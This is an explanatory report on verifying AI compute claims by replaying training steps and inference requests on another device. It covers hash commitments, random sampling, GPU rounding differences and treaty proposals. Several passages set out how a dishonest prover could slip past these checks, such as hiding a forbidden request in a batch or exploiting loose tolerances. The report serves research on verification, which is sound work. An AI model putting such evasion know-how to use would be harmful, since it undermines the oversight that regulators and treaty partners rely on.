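# Verifying Claimed Machine-Learning Computation by Replaying It on Another Device

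## Checking a computation by running it again

Replay checks a claim about a past computation by running the claimed program again on the claimed input and seeing whether it produces the same output. This is useful in artificial intelligence because the owner of a large data center knows what its chips have been doing, while outsiders mostly do not. Training a forbidden model uses the same hardware as training a harmless one and looks much the same from outside.

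The prover runs a computation and makes claims about it. The verifier checks those claims and does not trust the prover. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, uses these terms for an AI developer and a government or international body, respectively, and later writers have mostly kept them. A claim consists of a program *f*, an input *x* and an output *y*. It is true if running *f* on *x* gives *y*, or *f(x) = y*, which is all that replay tests. For instance, a cloud company might claim that a certain language model produced a certain answer to a given question.

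### What the prover has to record

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions. Many of the numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed while people use the model. Large language models have billions of weights.

Training changes the weights in small steps, thousands or millions of them in a large run. In each step, the chips run the network on a batch of examples from the training data and compute the loss, which measures how far the results are from the desired ones. They then work out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss; the list of these effects is the gradient. The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into new weights. Common optimizers such as Adam also keep running averages of earlier gradients, called the optimizer state, so the next step depends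 on more than the current weights. Training also uses random numbers, for example to shuffle the data, but a generator derives the whole sequence from one starting number, the random seed. With weights *W*, optimizer state *S*, batch *D* and seed *r*, the claim for one training step is *f(W, S, D, r) = (W′, S′)*. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and training state at one moment, and a replay can start from any checkpoint the developer has kept.

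Inference means using the finished model. The software splits a user's prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for each token. During decode, it produces the answer one token per pass through the network. Each pass gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses these probabilities and the seed to pick one, which it adds to the input for the next pass. To keep the chips busy, a server processes requests from many users in the same pass. The number of inputs a chip processes together, called the batch size, changes from moment to moment with the traffic.

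| | One training step | One inference request |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Training code and its settings | Model code and the settings for picking tokens |
| Starting numbers | A checkpoint: weights and optimizer state | The model's weights |
| Input | The batch of training data | The prompt |
| Source of chance | Random seed | Random seed |
| Output to compare | The new weights and optimizer state | The tokens of the answer, perhaps with some intermediate numbers |

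To match the original bit for bit, a replay also needs details such as the exact software version and the batch size, because these can change how the chip rounds its results. Records of training take up far more space than records of individual requests. Millions of requests share one set of weights, so the record of a single request can point to the weights and otherwise holds little more than text. Each stretch of training starts from its own checkpoint, which according to Shavit may take up terabytes, and the prover has to keep it until the verifier has had a chance to ask for it.

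### Commit first, choose afterwards

Rerunning everything would take as much computation as the original work, so the verifier reruns only a sample. For this check to work, the prover must fix all its records before the verifier chooses the sample. It can do so with a cryptographic hash, a short string that a public formula computes from a file. Nobody has a practical way to find a second file with the same string, or to work back from the string to a file that is hard to guess. A prover who hands over the hash of a record has made a commitment, which keeps the record secret but prevents the prover from changing it unnoticed.

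The basic protocol then runs as follows.

1. The prover does its work, keeps a record of each piece, and sends the verifier a hash of every record.
2. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random. This is the random challenge.
3. The prover supplies the records behind those hashes, and a checking device confirms that they fit.
4. A replay device runs the recorded program on the recorded input.
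5. The checking device compares the new output with the output in the record.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how this sequence could work between two hostile states. The hashes come from network taps, devices that fingerprint all data passing through a cable, so the verifier doesn't have to rely on the prover to log its own traffic. The records never leave the prover's site. When the verifier issues a challenge, they go to an isolated set of computers there, and if the check succeeds, the verifier may learn only that the challenged hashes passed.

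Suppose a provider's log lists ten requests as answered by the large model that customers pay for, but a cheaper model answered request 7. The verifier already has the hashes of all ten records when it picks three requests at random, and there is a 3 in 10 chance that request 7 is among them. If it is, the provider can hand over the false record, but rerunning the request on the large model will produce a different answer. The provider can instead answer the request again with the large model and hand over a corrected record, but that record will not match the hash. If the provider hands over nothing, Cankaya's protocol treats the missing record as an outright failure.

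If the verifier instead announces that it will check requests 2, 5 and 9 before the provider sends its hashes, the provider can run only those three on the large model and invent records for the other seven. The verifier does as much work as before but has no chance of finding the false records. A predictable choice causes the same problem even if the provider sends its hashes first, because a provider who knows that the verifier always checks even-numbered requests can cheat on the odd ones. Sending the hashes first and choosing unpredictably still won't reveal an eleventh job that the provider never logged. To find that, the verifier needs a separate account of what the chips were doing.

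### Why a spot check can be enough

A 30 percent chance of detection is a poor defense against an opponent who does not mind being caught. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell described a covert adversary, who will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. In Cankaya's summary, such an adversary has no reason to cheat once the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. The provider in the example saves a few cents on request 7. If being caught would lose it the customer, a 30 percent risk is far too high, and 1 percent might be too. The risk also grows with repetition, so a provider who puts one false request in each of ten such logs has about a 3 percent chance of never being caught.

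Shavit and Cankaya both assume a covert adversary, which is reasonable for states inside an agreement. A government that signs a treaty and secretly breaks it wants the other side to keep complying, so it has to avoid being caught even once. The assumption fails for a government that has already decided to leave the agreement.

This reasoning has a weak point, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. Fraud can cause a mismatch, but so can a cosmic ray that flips a bit or a fault in the checking software, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which one happened. If the prover can plausibly blame a malfunction, it faces lighter consequences when caught, which weakens the deterrent. But if the verifier treats every malfunction as fraud, false alarms will wreck the agreement. Cankaya wants the two sides to run tests to learn what the usual false alarms look like, and to agree in advance on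 how an investigation proceeds from there. The problem is serious for replay because running the computation on a different chip routinely produces small mismatches.

### Who wants such checks

Most of this literature is written for states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot tell whether rivals are doing the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a disadvantage. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, lists the amount of computing power, and its division between training and inference, among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI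 companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

A national regulator could use the same checks on domestic companies. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that outside auditors verify the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, specify the log behind such a report. The company would record the chip type, time, model and tokens for each customer request, and the code and datasets for research work. These entries are close to claims in the sense used here, and an auditor with a suitable machine could test entries by replay. Some customer requests could not be replayed because their text would be gone, since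 Dean and Larsen exempt companies from keeping transcripts where a customer has a no-retention arrangement.

Customers who rent computing have a similar worry on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) notes that a user cannot check which model wrote a response; a routing service may have substituted a cheaper one, or an attacker may have altered the text in transit. Clients who pay a cloud company to train a model would also like to know that nobody planted a backdoor in it. Instead of replay, Anthropic is pursuing cryptographic proofs that accompany a response and show that the promised model produced it. In 2023 Shavit judged such proofs too inefficient for checking large training runs. Replay has the advantage of requiring only a second computer and no new mathematics.

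### From Shavit's framework to Plan A

Shavit's 2023 paper is the starting point for most later work on replay as a tool of arms control. It aims to let a government verify that nobody has used a large stock of AI chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. At random moments, built-in software on each chip would copy the portion of the model's weights in its memory and store a hash of the copy. The developer would keep what Shavit calls a training transcript: the settings and seed, the data in order, and the checkpoints. Inspectors would track who owns which chips, examine a random sample of them, and demand the transcript of the run behind every stored hash. Shavit estimated that inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching, within 30 days, a run of about 10^25 operations (the scale of the largest models at the time) anywhere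 in the world. This would take about 232 people, slightly fewer than the number of active inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

To check whether the transcript is forged, the verifier reruns short segments of the training. It starts from one checkpoint, trains with the recorded data up to the next, and accepts if the resulting weights are close enough to the recorded ones, a test that Shavit borrows from earlier work on proving who trained a model. Shavit argues against rerunning the whole training run because the developer would not reveal its data and weights, the rerun would take as much compute as the original, and small hardware-level differences would make the two runs diverge. To protect the developer's secrets, the rerun takes place on a cluster of chips that both parties trust and that is cut off from outside networks. The developer hands over hashes at first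 and provides the actual data only inside that cluster.

Baker and colleagues place replay within a larger scheme. They separate declared uses of computing power, which the verifier must check for accuracy, from undeclared uses, which it must rule out by other means. They describe six largely independent layers of evidence, from security features inside chips to whistleblowers. Replay is used mainly in the layer built on sensors, where physically secured chips rerun parts of the declared workloads. In the same layer, power meters and similar instruments show whether the declared work adds up to the total performed by the data center's chips. This second check addresses the eleventh request that never entered the log. Baker and colleagues do not present any of this as ready. Their unsolved problems include detecting code and data that a cheater has designed to pass a partial rerun, and they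 expect determined states to get around the technical layers until research has advanced considerably.

The most ambitious recent proposal is the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in July 2026 in which the United States and China agree to delay AI that far exceeds human abilities until 2040. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stress that they are recommending this course, not predicting it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones (the forecasters think they could find 98.5 percent), and move them into data centers that the other side may audit. The plan would first allow only inference on the monitored chips and add verified training later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*,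 warns against taking this priority on inference too far. Network taps would record what goes in and out of the racks, and replaying a random sample would show whether the outputs follow from the inputs.

Astral Codex Ten estimates that the necessary technology is one to two years away. The timing matters because, as David (in Somerville) (2026) observes in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centers off, and working verification tools would allow them to be switched back on.

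Each of these proposals needs a machine to do the rerunning. Shavit proposed a cluster that both sides trust, but expected that keeping it compatible with the developer's chips would be difficult. Cankaya considers such shared trust close to impossible between rival states. Researchers have hidden a malicious function in a chip by altering only the chemical doping of the silicon, which leaves no added circuitry for an inspector to find. Thirty years of work on nuclear treaties produced no jointly trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips. Each side therefore has to rely on devices that it alone trusts. This is a problem for the verifier because an exact replay seems to need the prover's kind of chip, which the verifier cannot trust, and the devices the verifier does trust give slightly different numbers.

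## Why the same program gives different numbers on different chips

Computers store numbers in a small, fixed number of bits, so a chip rounds the result of almost every addition. Two chips that round at different points in a long calculation end up with slightly different totals, even though both are working correctly. Some of these differences come from the hardware and others from the software, which reorders the additions to suit the chip and the amount of work waiting for it.

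### Rounding makes the order of addition matter

AI chips calculate with floating-point numbers, which, like scientific notation, consist of a few significant digits and an exponent that gives the position of the point. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates this with three-digit decimal numbers. 1,230 is written as 1.23 × 10³ and 23.4 as 2.34 × 10¹. Their exact sum is 1,253.4, but the format keeps only three digits, so the result is 1.25 × 10³ and the last 3.4 is lost.

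Real formats do the same in binary. One bit holds the sign, some hold the exponent, and the rest hold the fraction, which means the digits after the leading 1. Three common formats are:

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest number | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |

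FP16 and BF16 take half the memory of FP32, and language models commonly run in BF16.

Because of rounding, (a + b) + c does not always equal a + (b + c) on a chip. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) show this in *Hawkeye* by adding 65504, −65504 and 1 in FP16. If the chip first adds 65504 and −65504, it gets 0, and adding 1 gives 1. If it first adds −65504 and 1, the exact result is −65503, but FP16 can represent only multiples of 32 at this size, so the chip rounds to −65504. Adding 65504 then gives 0.

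The order of addition also matters for smaller numbers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, their sum of 0.0043 is just large enough to round the total up to the next BF16 number after 1, about 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, each is too small to change the result, which stays at 1.

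Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and each number in the result is the sum of many products, often thousands. Programmers call such a sum a reduction, and the order in which a chip adds the numbers is the reduction order. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all very close to the exact answer of zero.

### What the chip fixes

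NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) multiply matrices in special units called tensor cores. The wiring of a tensor core determines how it adds numbers, and software cannot change that. NVIDIA does not document the details, so researchers have worked them out by feeding in chosen numbers and studying the results.

*Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) describes how an A100, a widely used data-center GPU, multiplies and adds FP16 or BF16 inputs. The tensor core multiplies eight pairs of numbers exactly, then adds the eight products to a running total, called the accumulator, in a single step. It finds the largest exponent among the nine numbers and shifts the others to line up with it, like lining up decimal points before adding on paper. It keeps 24 binary places after the point of the largest number and cuts off everything beyond them, even where ordinary rounding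 would round up. The sum, truncated to FP32, becomes the running total for the next eight products.

Other generations follow the same scheme with different sizes. The V100, from 2017, adds four products at a time and keeps 23 places, while the newer H100 and B200 add sixteen and keep 25. The total can also depend on which factors were multiplied to get a product. On a V100, adding two tiny numbers to 2.25 gives different totals depending on whether the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5 or 1 × 2.25, because the chip lines up the products before putting their exponents into standard form.

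Badash and colleagues used two NVIDIA data-center GPUs to multiply two lists of four FP16 numbers, (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001), pair by pair and add the products. The exact answer is about 0.002. They report 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100.

The 0 follows from the adding pattern. The products are 65504, 0.001, −65504 and 0.001. Since 65504 lies between 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶, 24 binary places reach down to 2⁻⁹, or about 0.00195. The tensor core truncates each 0.001 to 0 because it is smaller than that, and 65504 and −65504 cancel, leaving 0.

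The 0.0020 is harder to explain. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the A100 and the L40S do FP16 arithmetic identically, and Badash and colleagues' tests agree, so an A100 tensor core should also give 0. An H100 should give 0.0020. Its 25th place is worth about 0.00098, so each 0.001 is kept as that amount, and the total is 0.00195, which rounds to 0.0020 at four decimals. Badash and colleagues do not explain their result. They may have named the wrong chip, or the software on the A100 may have added the products in a different order. If it cancels the two large numbers first, both small ones are kept.

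Chips from different companies differ more. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) found in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* that AMD's MI100 adds four FP16 products without losing any digits and then rounds to the nearest FP32 number, whereas NVIDIA's chips truncate. AMD's own generations also differ. Khattak and colleagues conclude that no software setting can make these matrix units agree across devices. Software can avoid them by using a GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, which follow IEEE 754, the international standard for rounding, and give the same bits on every NVIDIA generation. But on an A100 or H100, NVIDIA's matrix units, called tensor cores, are at least ten times as fast for some calculations.

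A language model also needs exponentials, to turn scores into probabilities, and square roots, to keep its intermediate numbers at a steady scale. IEEE 754 does not prescribe the exact result of an exponential. NVIDIA's chips approximate these functions in separate units, using lookup tables in the silicon that vary between generations. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the results always repeat on the same kind of chip but can differ from the correctly rounded value by up to two steps in the last digit. The sines and cosines that mark each token's position come from a software library, and NVIDIA's library gives slightly different values from the libraries used on ordinary processors.

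### What the software changes

A tensor core handles only a small block of a matrix at a time. A program called a kernel determines how to cut a large multiplication into blocks and how to combine the results. NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library, cuBLAS, contains many kernels and selects one based on the chip and the matrix shapes.

A kernel usually divides the output matrix into tiles and gives each tile to one of the GPU's processors. In an example from Thinking Machines, an output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers is divided into 64 tiles of 128 by 128. An A100 has 108 processors and an H100 has 132, so many would sit idle. To use them, the kernel can split each long sum in two, have a different processor compute each half, and add the two results at the end. This saves time but changes the order in which the numbers are added, which changes the rounding.

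Batch size matters for the same reason. Each request in a batch adds rows to the matrix, so a server with few requests has few tiles and gains more from splitting the sums. With a single request, the fastest kernels often don't use tensor cores. When a model is too large for one GPU, several GPUs may each compute part of a sum, and the way they combine the parts also affects the rounding.

A new version of the library can bring new kernels or new rules for choosing among them. NVIDIA promises the same bits at every run only within one version of the toolkit, on GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of processors, according to documentation a user quotes in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*. NVIDIA also warns that changing the number of threads or the layout of the data in memory can change the bits.

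Because of this, two chips can give different results even when their basic arithmetic is the same. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven FP32 matrix multiplications through cuBLAS on an A100, an L40S and an H100. The A100 and the L40S gave different bits on all seven. Whenever any two chips' results differed, at least 88 percent of the output numbers were different. Cooper and colleagues attribute the few exact matches between chips to cuBLAS happening to choose the same kernel for both.

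Some software chooses its kernel by timing several candidates on the machine and keeping the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on all three GPUs, it selected the same configuration for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the choice for one shape in nine, because the order of near-equal candidates varied between timings.

### Repeatable results and random ones

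Engineers use the word "nondeterminism" for two different things. In the first, the same chip, software and batch size give the same bits every time, but changing any of them may change the bits. In the second, the result can vary from run to run even when every setting stays the same. The distinction matters because a replay can copy the settings the prover recorded, but it cannot reproduce random variation between runs.

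Atomic additions introduce real randomness. When many processors have to add their partial results to the same place in memory, a programmer can let each one add its number as soon as it finishes. The hardware guarantees that every number is added, but it doesn't guarantee the order. The order depends on unpredictable timing, such as which processor had to wait for data, and a different order can change how the sum is rounded.

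Commercial language models give varying answers to the same question even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines argued that this happens because the number of other people using the service determines the batch size, which affects the reduction order. Many people had blamed races between atomic additions, but a language model answering a prompt typically performs no atomic additions, and a GPU that multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times produced the same bits every time. The server would repeat its answers if all the same requests arrived together again, but a single user can't control the other requests, so the variation looks random.

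To test this, Thinking Machines gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company switched to kernels whose reduction order does not depend on the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

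This is strong evidence, although it comes from one model and one prompt. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) accepts the diagnosis and makes it more precise. With standard matrix kernels, a request's result depends on the size of the batch, but not on its position in the batch or the contents of the other requests. This makes replay easier because the prover can record the batch size and leave out the other customers' prompts.

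Language models usually answer without atomic additions, but there are exceptions. Many providers store a model's weights as small integers to save memory, and a kernel converts them back to floating-point numbers during the calculation. Cankaya ran a version of Qwen 3 8B compressed this way in vLLM, a popular program for serving models, and got identical results on every run. When he turned off the default kernel, vLLM fell back on an older one, exllama, whose code contains atomic additions. The results then differed between runs with the same settings. He found no other source of true randomness in his inference tests. Training uses atomic additions more often.

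A prover that uses such a kernel cannot reliably reproduce its own numbers, even on the same chip. A verifier that wants exact matches therefore has to rule out these kernels in advance, because otherwise the prover could blame them for any mismatch.

### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

A tiny numerical difference has no visible effect on most tokens, because the most probable token is well ahead of the others. But sometimes the top two are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues show a model that, on one setup, gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. On another setup, it gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent at the same point. At temperature 0, the two answers diverge at this word.

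Cooper and colleagues found such near-ties at about 1 percent of positions, where the leading token was no more than about 10 percent more probable than the runner-up. Moving from one GPU to another in BF16 typically shifted the ratio of the two probabilities by around 6 percent. A 1,000-token answer therefore has about ten positions where a change of chip could plausibly change which token is chosen. Across the A100, L40S and H100, between 31 and 100 percent of answers differed on at least one pair of GPUs, depending on the model and the test. Varying the batches on a single GPU changed at most 25 percent of answers.

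More precise arithmetic reduces the problem but does not remove it. Cooper and colleagues found that the number of flips falls roughly in proportion to the size of the rounding errors, with no threshold below which flips stop. In FP32, up to 0.5 percent of answers still differed between GPUs.

Once one token changes, the model continues from a different text. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under ordinary traffic, with answers of 512 tokens. In most cases they looked at, the two answers matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, almost no tokens matched at the same position.

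The effect is largest in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Yuan and colleagues ran one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on 12 setups that combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. All runs used BF16 and temperature 0. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation across setups was about 9 percentage points for accuracy and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older type of model without long reasoning, varied by less than 2 points and about 200 tokens.

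The 9-point variation in accuracy amounts to fewer than three problems, since the test has only 30 problems. On the larger test MATH500, the same reasoning model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point, although more than 90 percent of its answers diverged at some point in the text. Rounding thus changes the text of an answer far more often than it changes whether the answer is right.

A verifier that replays an honest claim on another kind of chip and compares only the final text will often find a mismatch. It can avoid most of these mismatches by feeding the recorded tokens back in at each pass instead of letting the replay continue from its own tokens. Both devices then work on the same input throughout, and only small numerical differences remain.

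### What two machines must share to agree exactly

If no kernel uses atomic additions on floating-point numbers, a replay of inference on NVIDIA hardware can match the original in every bit. Cankaya lists what the two machines must have in common, besides the prompt and the settings for picking tokens:

- **The chip model.** Individual cards of the same model give the same results.
- **The weights**, in exactly the number format in which the prover used them.
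- **The division of the model** among several chips, which may differ between prefill and decode.
- **The software**, including the versions of NVIDIA's toolkit, the machine-learning framework and the attention code, and any custom kernels.
- **The batch size** at each pass. If a pass mixes prefill and decode, the record must also show which requests were in which phase and how long they were.

Only the batch size changes while a server is running, and recording it takes one integer per pass. Version numbers may not be enough for software that picks its kernels by timing them, since Cooper and colleagues saw the choice change on a single machine. In that case, the record should also name the kernel used.

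Differences in the prompt can also change the output. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for the Llama 3.2 models inserts the current date into the hidden instructions at the start of each conversation. When their experiments ran past midnight, supposedly identical requests had different inputs, and up to 38 percent of the answers changed for a reason unrelated to the hardware. A replay weeks later would have the same problem unless the prover had recorded the full text the model received.

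## What an exact match reveals that an approximate match hides

A verifier can compare a replay with the original in two ways. An exact match requires the outputs to agree in every bit. A tolerance match lets them differ by up to an agreed amount, so the verifier can use another kind of chip. But the verifier will then miss any change a dishonest prover makes that moves the outputs by less than the tolerance.

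The verifier also has to choose which numbers to compare. The text of an answer often doesn't show small changes in the computation, since rounding differences leave most tokens the same. The probabilities behind the tokens and the intermediate results inside the network are far more sensitive. Cankaya proposes that the prover keep a hash of one late intermediate result, such as the last layer's output at the last token of a long text. Nearly everything the chip computed earlier feeds into that result, so one hash can be used to check the whole calculation. A plain hash works only for an exact match, because changing a single bit of the result produces a completely different hash.

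### Rounding errors as a fingerprint

Cankaya ran language models in dozens of setups to find out which differences between setups change the numbers. He rented NVIDIA GPUs from two cloud companies and used models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families. He ran them with unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, another common program for running models, and left off the settings that make results repeatable but slow the computation. The prompts were typically about 10,000 tokens long, and in decode he fed every run the same tokens.

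He recorded the logarithms of each run's token probabilities and, where the software allowed it, intermediate results. To compare two runs, he squared the difference at each position, added the squares and took the square root of the sum. This is the ordinary geometric distance between two lists of numbers, and it is zero only if the lists are identical.

With all settings fixed, the distance was zero, except for the compressed models whose kernels use atomic additions. In one test, the same prompt ran ten times on each of seven GPU products, and the ten runs on each product matched bit for bit. Two versions of the A100, one from each cloud company, also matched each other. Two versions of the H100 matched each other and the H200, a later product with the same arithmetic units but different memory. Between an A100 and an H100, the distance was 0.526. An exact match therefore identifies the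 design of the arithmetic units, but it cannot identify an individual card or show whether the prover used an H100 or an H200.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports less consistent results from 20 repeat runs of a fixed model on a GPU, each with the same input as an earlier run. Only sixteen matched the earlier run token for token. An honest prover with that setup would fail about a fifth of its exact checks, so it would have to find and remove the cause before it could agree to such checks.

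### Which differences survive a change of chip

Cankaya then asked what a verifier could still detect if it replayed the work on another kind of GPU. He measured the distance between a claimed run on one chip and a replay with a different setting on the other, then divided it by the distance between runs on the two chips when all settings match. A ratio near 1 means the hardware difference hides the change of setting.

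Some changes stood out clearly between an A100 and an H100. Changing the algorithm for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, gave a ratio of 10.5 in prefill and 5.0 in decode. Swapping one method of 4-bit quantization (storing the weights in fewer bits) for another gave 26.7 and 21.0. But varying the batch size between 1 and 17 gave only 1.08 and 1.03, and tensor parallelism, which splits each matrix multiplication among several GPUs, gave 0.90 in prefill.

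The table combines these measurements with Cankaya's tests on identical hardware.

| What differs from the claim | Replay on an identical chip | Replay on a different chip |
|---|---|---|
| Model or input | Visible | Visible |
| Attention algorithm | Visible | Visible |
| Quantization method | Visible | Visible |
| Batch size in decode | Usually visible | Hidden |
| Tensor parallelism | Visible | Hidden |
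| Version of NVIDIA's libraries | Visible if the kernels changed | Hidden |
| Batch size in prefill | Hidden above about 4,000 tokens | Hidden |
| Pipeline parallelism | Hidden | Hidden |

Batch size and tensor parallelism only change the order of the additions, so their effects are about as large as those of using a different chip. A different attention algorithm or quantization method changes the calculation itself. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a different set of layers, and the GPUs pass finished results along without changing the order of the additions. One model produced the same bits on one, two and four A100s.

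The effect of a library update depends on what NVIDIA changed. Moving from version 11.8 of its toolkit to 12.1 shifted the intermediate results on an A100 by 1 to 5 percent, but the move from 12.8 to 12.9 did not affect them because NVIDIA had not changed the A100's kernels.

The entry for prefill corrects an earlier claim. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI governance*, Cankaya's December 2025 summary of the experiments, lists prefill batch size among the things that leave no trace. His 2026 paper finds that this holds only for texts of more than about 4,000 tokens. A long prompt gives the GPU enough rows to work on that the library tends to use the same kernel whatever the batch size. With shorter prompts, the kernel varies with batch size, which changes the bits. Many real prompts are too long for a verifier to detect batch size this way. Cankaya cites an average prompt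 length of about 5,400 tokens in late 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models.

In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025) had already used such traces in two ways to work out what hardware a provider was running. For image models, they altered pictures until the same model gave different labels on different setups. The model labeled one picture a frog when run in 16-bit numbers and a plane when run in 8-bit numbers. For language models, they had the model produce random words, collected its raw scores for the most likely tokens, and trained a classifier to recognize the GPU from patterns in the digits of those scores.

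Zhang and colleagues identified the GPU with 83.9 to 100 percent accuracy when they had their own copy of the model, and with up to three times the accuracy of random guessing when they could reach it only through a provider's interface. They could not distinguish the RTX 8000 from the RTX 2080 Ti, which is of the same generation. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) also reports that rounding can identify a type of GPU but not an individual card. A classifier gives a probable answer without a full record of the settings. An exact replay needs that record, but it can confirm at once all the settings that affect the numbers.

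### A hidden request in the batch

Suppose a GPU decodes five requests in one batch, but the prover logs only the four from customers and leaves out the fifth, which is for work that an agreement forbids. During decode, a GPU spends most of its time reading the weights from memory, and one read serves the whole batch. The fifth request therefore adds little time, and a verifier who only timed the server could easily miss it.

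However, the fifth request can change the reduction order because it raises the batch size from four to five. If it does, the probabilities the prover has already committed to for the four logged requests will differ in their last digits from those of a true batch of four.

Suppose a record declares a batch of four requests. A verifier with an identical chip replays them at that batch size and gets different bits. Since repeating the same computation on this hardware always gives the same bits, something in the record must be wrong. The verifier can then try other batch sizes, and if a batch size of five gives a match, it has found the discrepancy.

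Even an honest record gives a mismatch when it is replayed on a different chip. Mismatches for records with the wrong batch size average about 1.03 times those for honest records, a difference Cankaya classes as undetectable. A tolerance wide enough to accept the honest records would accept the false ones too.

Even on identical hardware, the verifier can miss the fifth request. In some of Cankaya's decode tests, neighboring batch sizes, such as four and five, gave exactly the same results. These coincidences became rarer as the text grew longer, so a prover that relied on them would have to choose carefully when to add the extra request.

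The prover could also log a batch of five and invent a harmless fifth request. The replay of the other four would then match, because the contents of neighboring requests never affected the results in Cankaya's tests. But the invented request would be in the log, and the verifier could choose to replay it too.

Kernels that give the same result at every batch size, like those from Thinking Machines, simplify replay because the prover no longer has to record the batch size. But they also remove the trace that batch size leaves in the output, so the verifier can't use it to tell how many requests the chip was handling. DeepSeek's V4 models already use such kernels. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results depend on whatever the verifier needs to check.

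A common shortcut is to feed the prompt and the recorded answer through the model in a single prefill pass. This is several times faster than generating the answer again one token at a time, but it has the same drawback. In a test on A100s alone, Cankaya found that it hid the batch size of the original decode, with a ratio of 0.98. The verifier has to repeat the decode to find the fifth request.

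### The case for tolerance

A customer who suspects that a provider has substituted a cheaper model rarely has the same chips as the provider or knows its exact software. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) agree in *DiFR* that checking is simple when hardware and software are fixed and the kernels are deterministic, since the verifier only has to run the model once and see whether the results are equal. They expect statistical checks to remain necessary elsewhere, because real services mix several types of GPU and use custom kernels.

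A verifier can set a tolerance by calculating how much error honest rounding can cause. *TAO* (2025) does this for each operation in a network and rejects results whose error exceeds either the theoretical limit or a threshold based on measurements. Such limits have to be loose in low-precision formats. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that the errors in BF16 were too large for a meaningful guarantee and left a gap that attackers could exploit.

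DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", instead gathers weak evidence from many tokens. It uses the way vLLM and similar programs pick a token. The model gives every possible token *i* a raw score *ℓᵢ*. The software draws a random number *gᵢ* for each token from the seed, multiplies it by the temperature *T*, and picks the token with the highest total:

*zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ*

A verifier who knows the seed can draw the same random numbers, so any disagreement must come from the raw scores. Each token's total is its raw score plus its random number. At each position, the verifier subtracts the total of the token in the answer from the total of the token it would have picked, and the difference is the penalty. Suppose the verifier's totals are 8.31 for "know", 8.30 for "have" and 2.10 for "banana". An answer with "know" gets a penalty of 0, one with "have" gets 0.01, and one with "banana"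 gets 6.21. Rounding easily explains a penalty of 0.01 but not one of 6.21. The verifier caps very large penalties, averages the penalties over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs.

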